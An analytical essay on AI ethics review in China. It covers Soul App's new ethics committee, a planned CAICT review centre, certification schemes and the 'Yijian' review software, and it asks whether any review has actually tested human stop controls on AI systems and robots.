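In 2024, 周维佳 and colleagues wrote that most research institutes and companies working on AI and other new technologies had not set up an ethics committee. They said some didn't see why ethics mattered, while others knew about the duty but avoided it. They gave no figures, and their article appeared only months after the 2023 measures took effect, so the situation may have improved since.

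Soul App, a Chinese social media company whose users can talk to AI characters, set up an AI ethics and governance committee on 23 June 2026. 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026) reports that it includes outside members from internet governance, ethics, sociology, youth research and law. Its tasks are to:

- set the company's AI ethics strategy
- assess new technologies and products in advance
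- train staff
- manage ethics incidents from detection to follow-up

Working groups of employees from departments such as security, algorithms, product and legal affairs will help with reviews and investigations.

The range of outside members is a good sign, especially for a service that may affect lonely or young users. One of them, Li Qingchuan, who heads a youth research centre in Shanghai, wants a way to correct mistakes when a model misreads a young person's emotions. Li warns that such a mistake, which an engineer might easily treat as minor, could harm the user a second time.

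The choice of chair is less reassuring. Tao Ming, the company's chief technology officer, chairs the committee, so he oversees reviews of technology that his own staff may have built. The measures don't prohibit this, but the committee's charter could require him to withdraw when his department proposes a project, and let an outside member lead the meeting.

It is too early to judge the committee by its effects. In March 2026, Soul introduced a reminder for people who spend a long time talking to AI, and in May it clarified its rules on AI use. Both came before the committee, so they aren't evidence that it works. The reminder encourages users to leave an interaction, which is relevant to the human control clause, but it doesn't test whether they can leave easily. 澎湃新闻 doesn't describe any project that the committee has changed or refused.

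Soul's motives are also unclear. Tao said the company wanted to make its models more controllable and trustworthy. The new rules on human-like AI were also due to take effect three weeks later. Zhong Lun reports that a working committee helps companies when they register an algorithm, which gives them a commercial reason to set one up. A company might act for all of these reasons. An outsider could learn more from the committee's first annual report, if Soul published it, than from the announcement.

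### Service centres and certification

Smaller companies may never be able to staff a good committee, so they depend on service centres. One of the most prominent was still being planned in August 2026. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under MIIT, planned to speed up work in the second half of the year on the centre, which would review AI projects and advise companies.

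CAICT's connection with MIIT should make it easier for the centre to find out what the regulator expects. But combining advice with review creates a conflict of interest. If the centre helps a company write its emergency plan and then reviews that plan, the reviewers are partly judging their colleagues' work. The ban on one centre doing both reviews of the same project doesn't cover this. The centre could avoid the conflict by refusing to review projects it has advised on.

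The pilot also tested certification for AI ethics management systems. 周维佳 and colleagues support certification for ethics committees because medical institutions in China and abroad already have such schemes, and common standards could improve quality and efficiency. An outside assessor might notice that a committee never keeps minutes or that its members have had no training. Certification of a management system would be much weaker evidence about a particular product, because a company with excellent procedures could still approve a robot whose stop button fails.

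### Software that helps reviewers

The "Yijian" (一鉴) system is an attempt to reduce the work of ethics review. Version 2.0 came out on 17 July 2026 at a forum of the World AI Conference. According to 每日经济新闻's *伦理审查智能体系统“一鉴”2.0发布* (2026), it uses AI agents and extends an earlier system for basic research to the ethics review of AI, mainly in medicine. The announcement gives no error rate or number of users, so it doesn't show how well the system works.

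In 张帆's article, Liu Yao, who heads the research office of a university hospital in Anhui, says such software can check whether a file is complete, whether its documents agree with each other, and whether a consent form mentions side effects and alternative treatments. In one of his examples, the recruitment target is 20 patients in the research plan but 200 in the consent form. Software can flag the mismatch before the team submits the file, which saves a round of corrections. Liu thinks AI can cover most of the common problems at the initial stage of a review.

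A program checking the file for the robot that moves patients could detect a missing emergency plan or conflicting stopping distances in two documents, but it couldn't predict whether a tired nurse would press the button in time. Liu also wants experts to decide whether the benefits justify the risks and whether a project should go ahead. He describes AI as the committee's assistant, not an independent reviewer.

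That seems the right division of work if the experts spend the time they save on harder questions. But a file that has passed an automated check looks more reliable, so a busy committee may question it less. If a team also uses AI to write the file, the documents may be complete and consistent even though nobody has tested the safeguards they describe. A committee could guard against this by using some of the time it saves to visit the project.

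### How good the reviews are

Chinese ethics committees have been criticized more than they have been measured. 周维佳 and colleagues, who write mainly from the perspective of medical ethics, describe committees that approve projects without a real review. They blame tight research funding deadlines, which leave committees little time to examine applications, and say some projects don't get a proper review even after they are funded. But their source for this is a 2021 article, which can't show that the 2023 measures failed.

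The same article reports that organisations care more about the speed of a review than its quality, and more about the initial review than the follow-up. It cites a 2023 study by 赵雪梅 and colleagues for these complaints but gives none of the study's figures. The study drew on research in 11 provinces, which makes the complaints more credible than a single hospital's experience would, but this doesn't show how common the problems were among AI companies or whether they have become rarer.

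In August 2026, 张帆 published complaints from a practitioner, Liu Junrong, about uneven ability and formal compliance, which suggest that the problems had not gone away. Liu also said that two hospitals of the same official grade can differ in how well they control risk, so a plan that protects patients at a leading hospital may not protect them elsewhere. This matters for human control because a robot that is easy to stop on a ward with plenty of nurses may be hard to stop where a single nurse covers the night shift.

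He suggested that hospitals joining a project could have two members quickly check the plan and the consent form, at least for riskier research. That would catch some local problems without repeating the whole review.

Both articles deal mostly with medicine, where committees have existed for much longer than in the AI industry. 周维佳 and colleagues consider hospital committees relatively mature and think other organisations could learn from them. If experienced hospital committees still vary so much, newly formed ones at software companies probably vary at least as widely. A good survey of AI companies would be much stronger evidence than this inference.

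### The case for building up gradually

Officials and their supporters present the services as a way to fix these weaknesses. Wei Yiming, an industry expert whom Yao quotes, called the 2026 measures an important "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing ethics system. Yao describes support for technical innovation in ethics review as central to the measures. On this view, a small company that has never conducted an ethics review needs training, examples and a place to ask for help more than a fine.

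Under the rules for medical research, more than half of all the committee's members must support a decision. The 2023 measures require two-thirds of those present. If only five members of a 15-member committee attend, four votes are therefore enough, compared with eight under the medical research rules. 周维佳 and colleagues say the change suits newly formed committees and smaller organisations. It makes reviews easier to hold, but it also lets a small part of a large committee approve a project.

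Building up gradually has several advantages. Experts in both AI and ethics are scarce, and the government can't create them by issuing a rule. If it had punished every inadequate review from the start, companies might have focused on perfecting their paperwork or hidden their projects. The pilot also lets officials find out which parts of the procedure don't work before more organisations rely on them.

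However, the duties came before most of this help. Companies with sensitive AI research have needed a committee since December 2023, and the AI pilot began two and a half years later. In that time, developers could release several generations of a system. Training also does little to stop organisations that understand the rules and choose to avoid them. For those cases, 周维佳 and colleagues want supervisors to investigate more and punish violations more severely. Help for companies that try to comply can be combined with penalties for those that conceal a project.

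### Whether any review has tested a stop control

None of these accounts describes a review in which someone tried to stop an AI system and measured what happened. Soul's committee assesses products in advance, but the report on it doesn't mention such a test. The pilot required ethics reviews and expert re-reviews, but SESEC's summary doesn't specify what reviewers had to test themselves. Geopolitechs mentions the human override in delivery and ride-hailing algorithms but includes no results from auditing it. Committees may have run such tests without publishing them, particularly where the details are commercially sensitive.

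The robot guideline of 30 November 2026 gives future reviewers a better reason to ask for a way to stop a robot. CCTV News reports that the guideline requires robots to always remain under effective human supervision and under control that lets people suspend them. The Chinese text uses the same verb for "suspend" (中止) as the 2021 human control clause. The guideline also covers termination (终止), so a committee that follows it would have to consider both temporary and permanent stops, which the 2021 clause doesn't require.

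Developers of robots that offer emotional interaction or long-term companionship should assess how hard it will be for users to leave, and provide ways to end both the interaction and the relationship. They must not design the robots to maximise usage time or users' emotional attachment. Reviewers could test part of this by asking volunteers to end a conversation and recording whether the robot tries to persuade them to stay.

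The guideline came out on the last day of the pilot, too late for the panels to use. MIIT's database of risk cases could still preserve the results of any stop tests the cities ran. Failed tests would be especially useful to other committees reviewing similar machines. SESEC's summary doesn't make clear whether the public, or even committees outside the pilot cities, will have access to the database.
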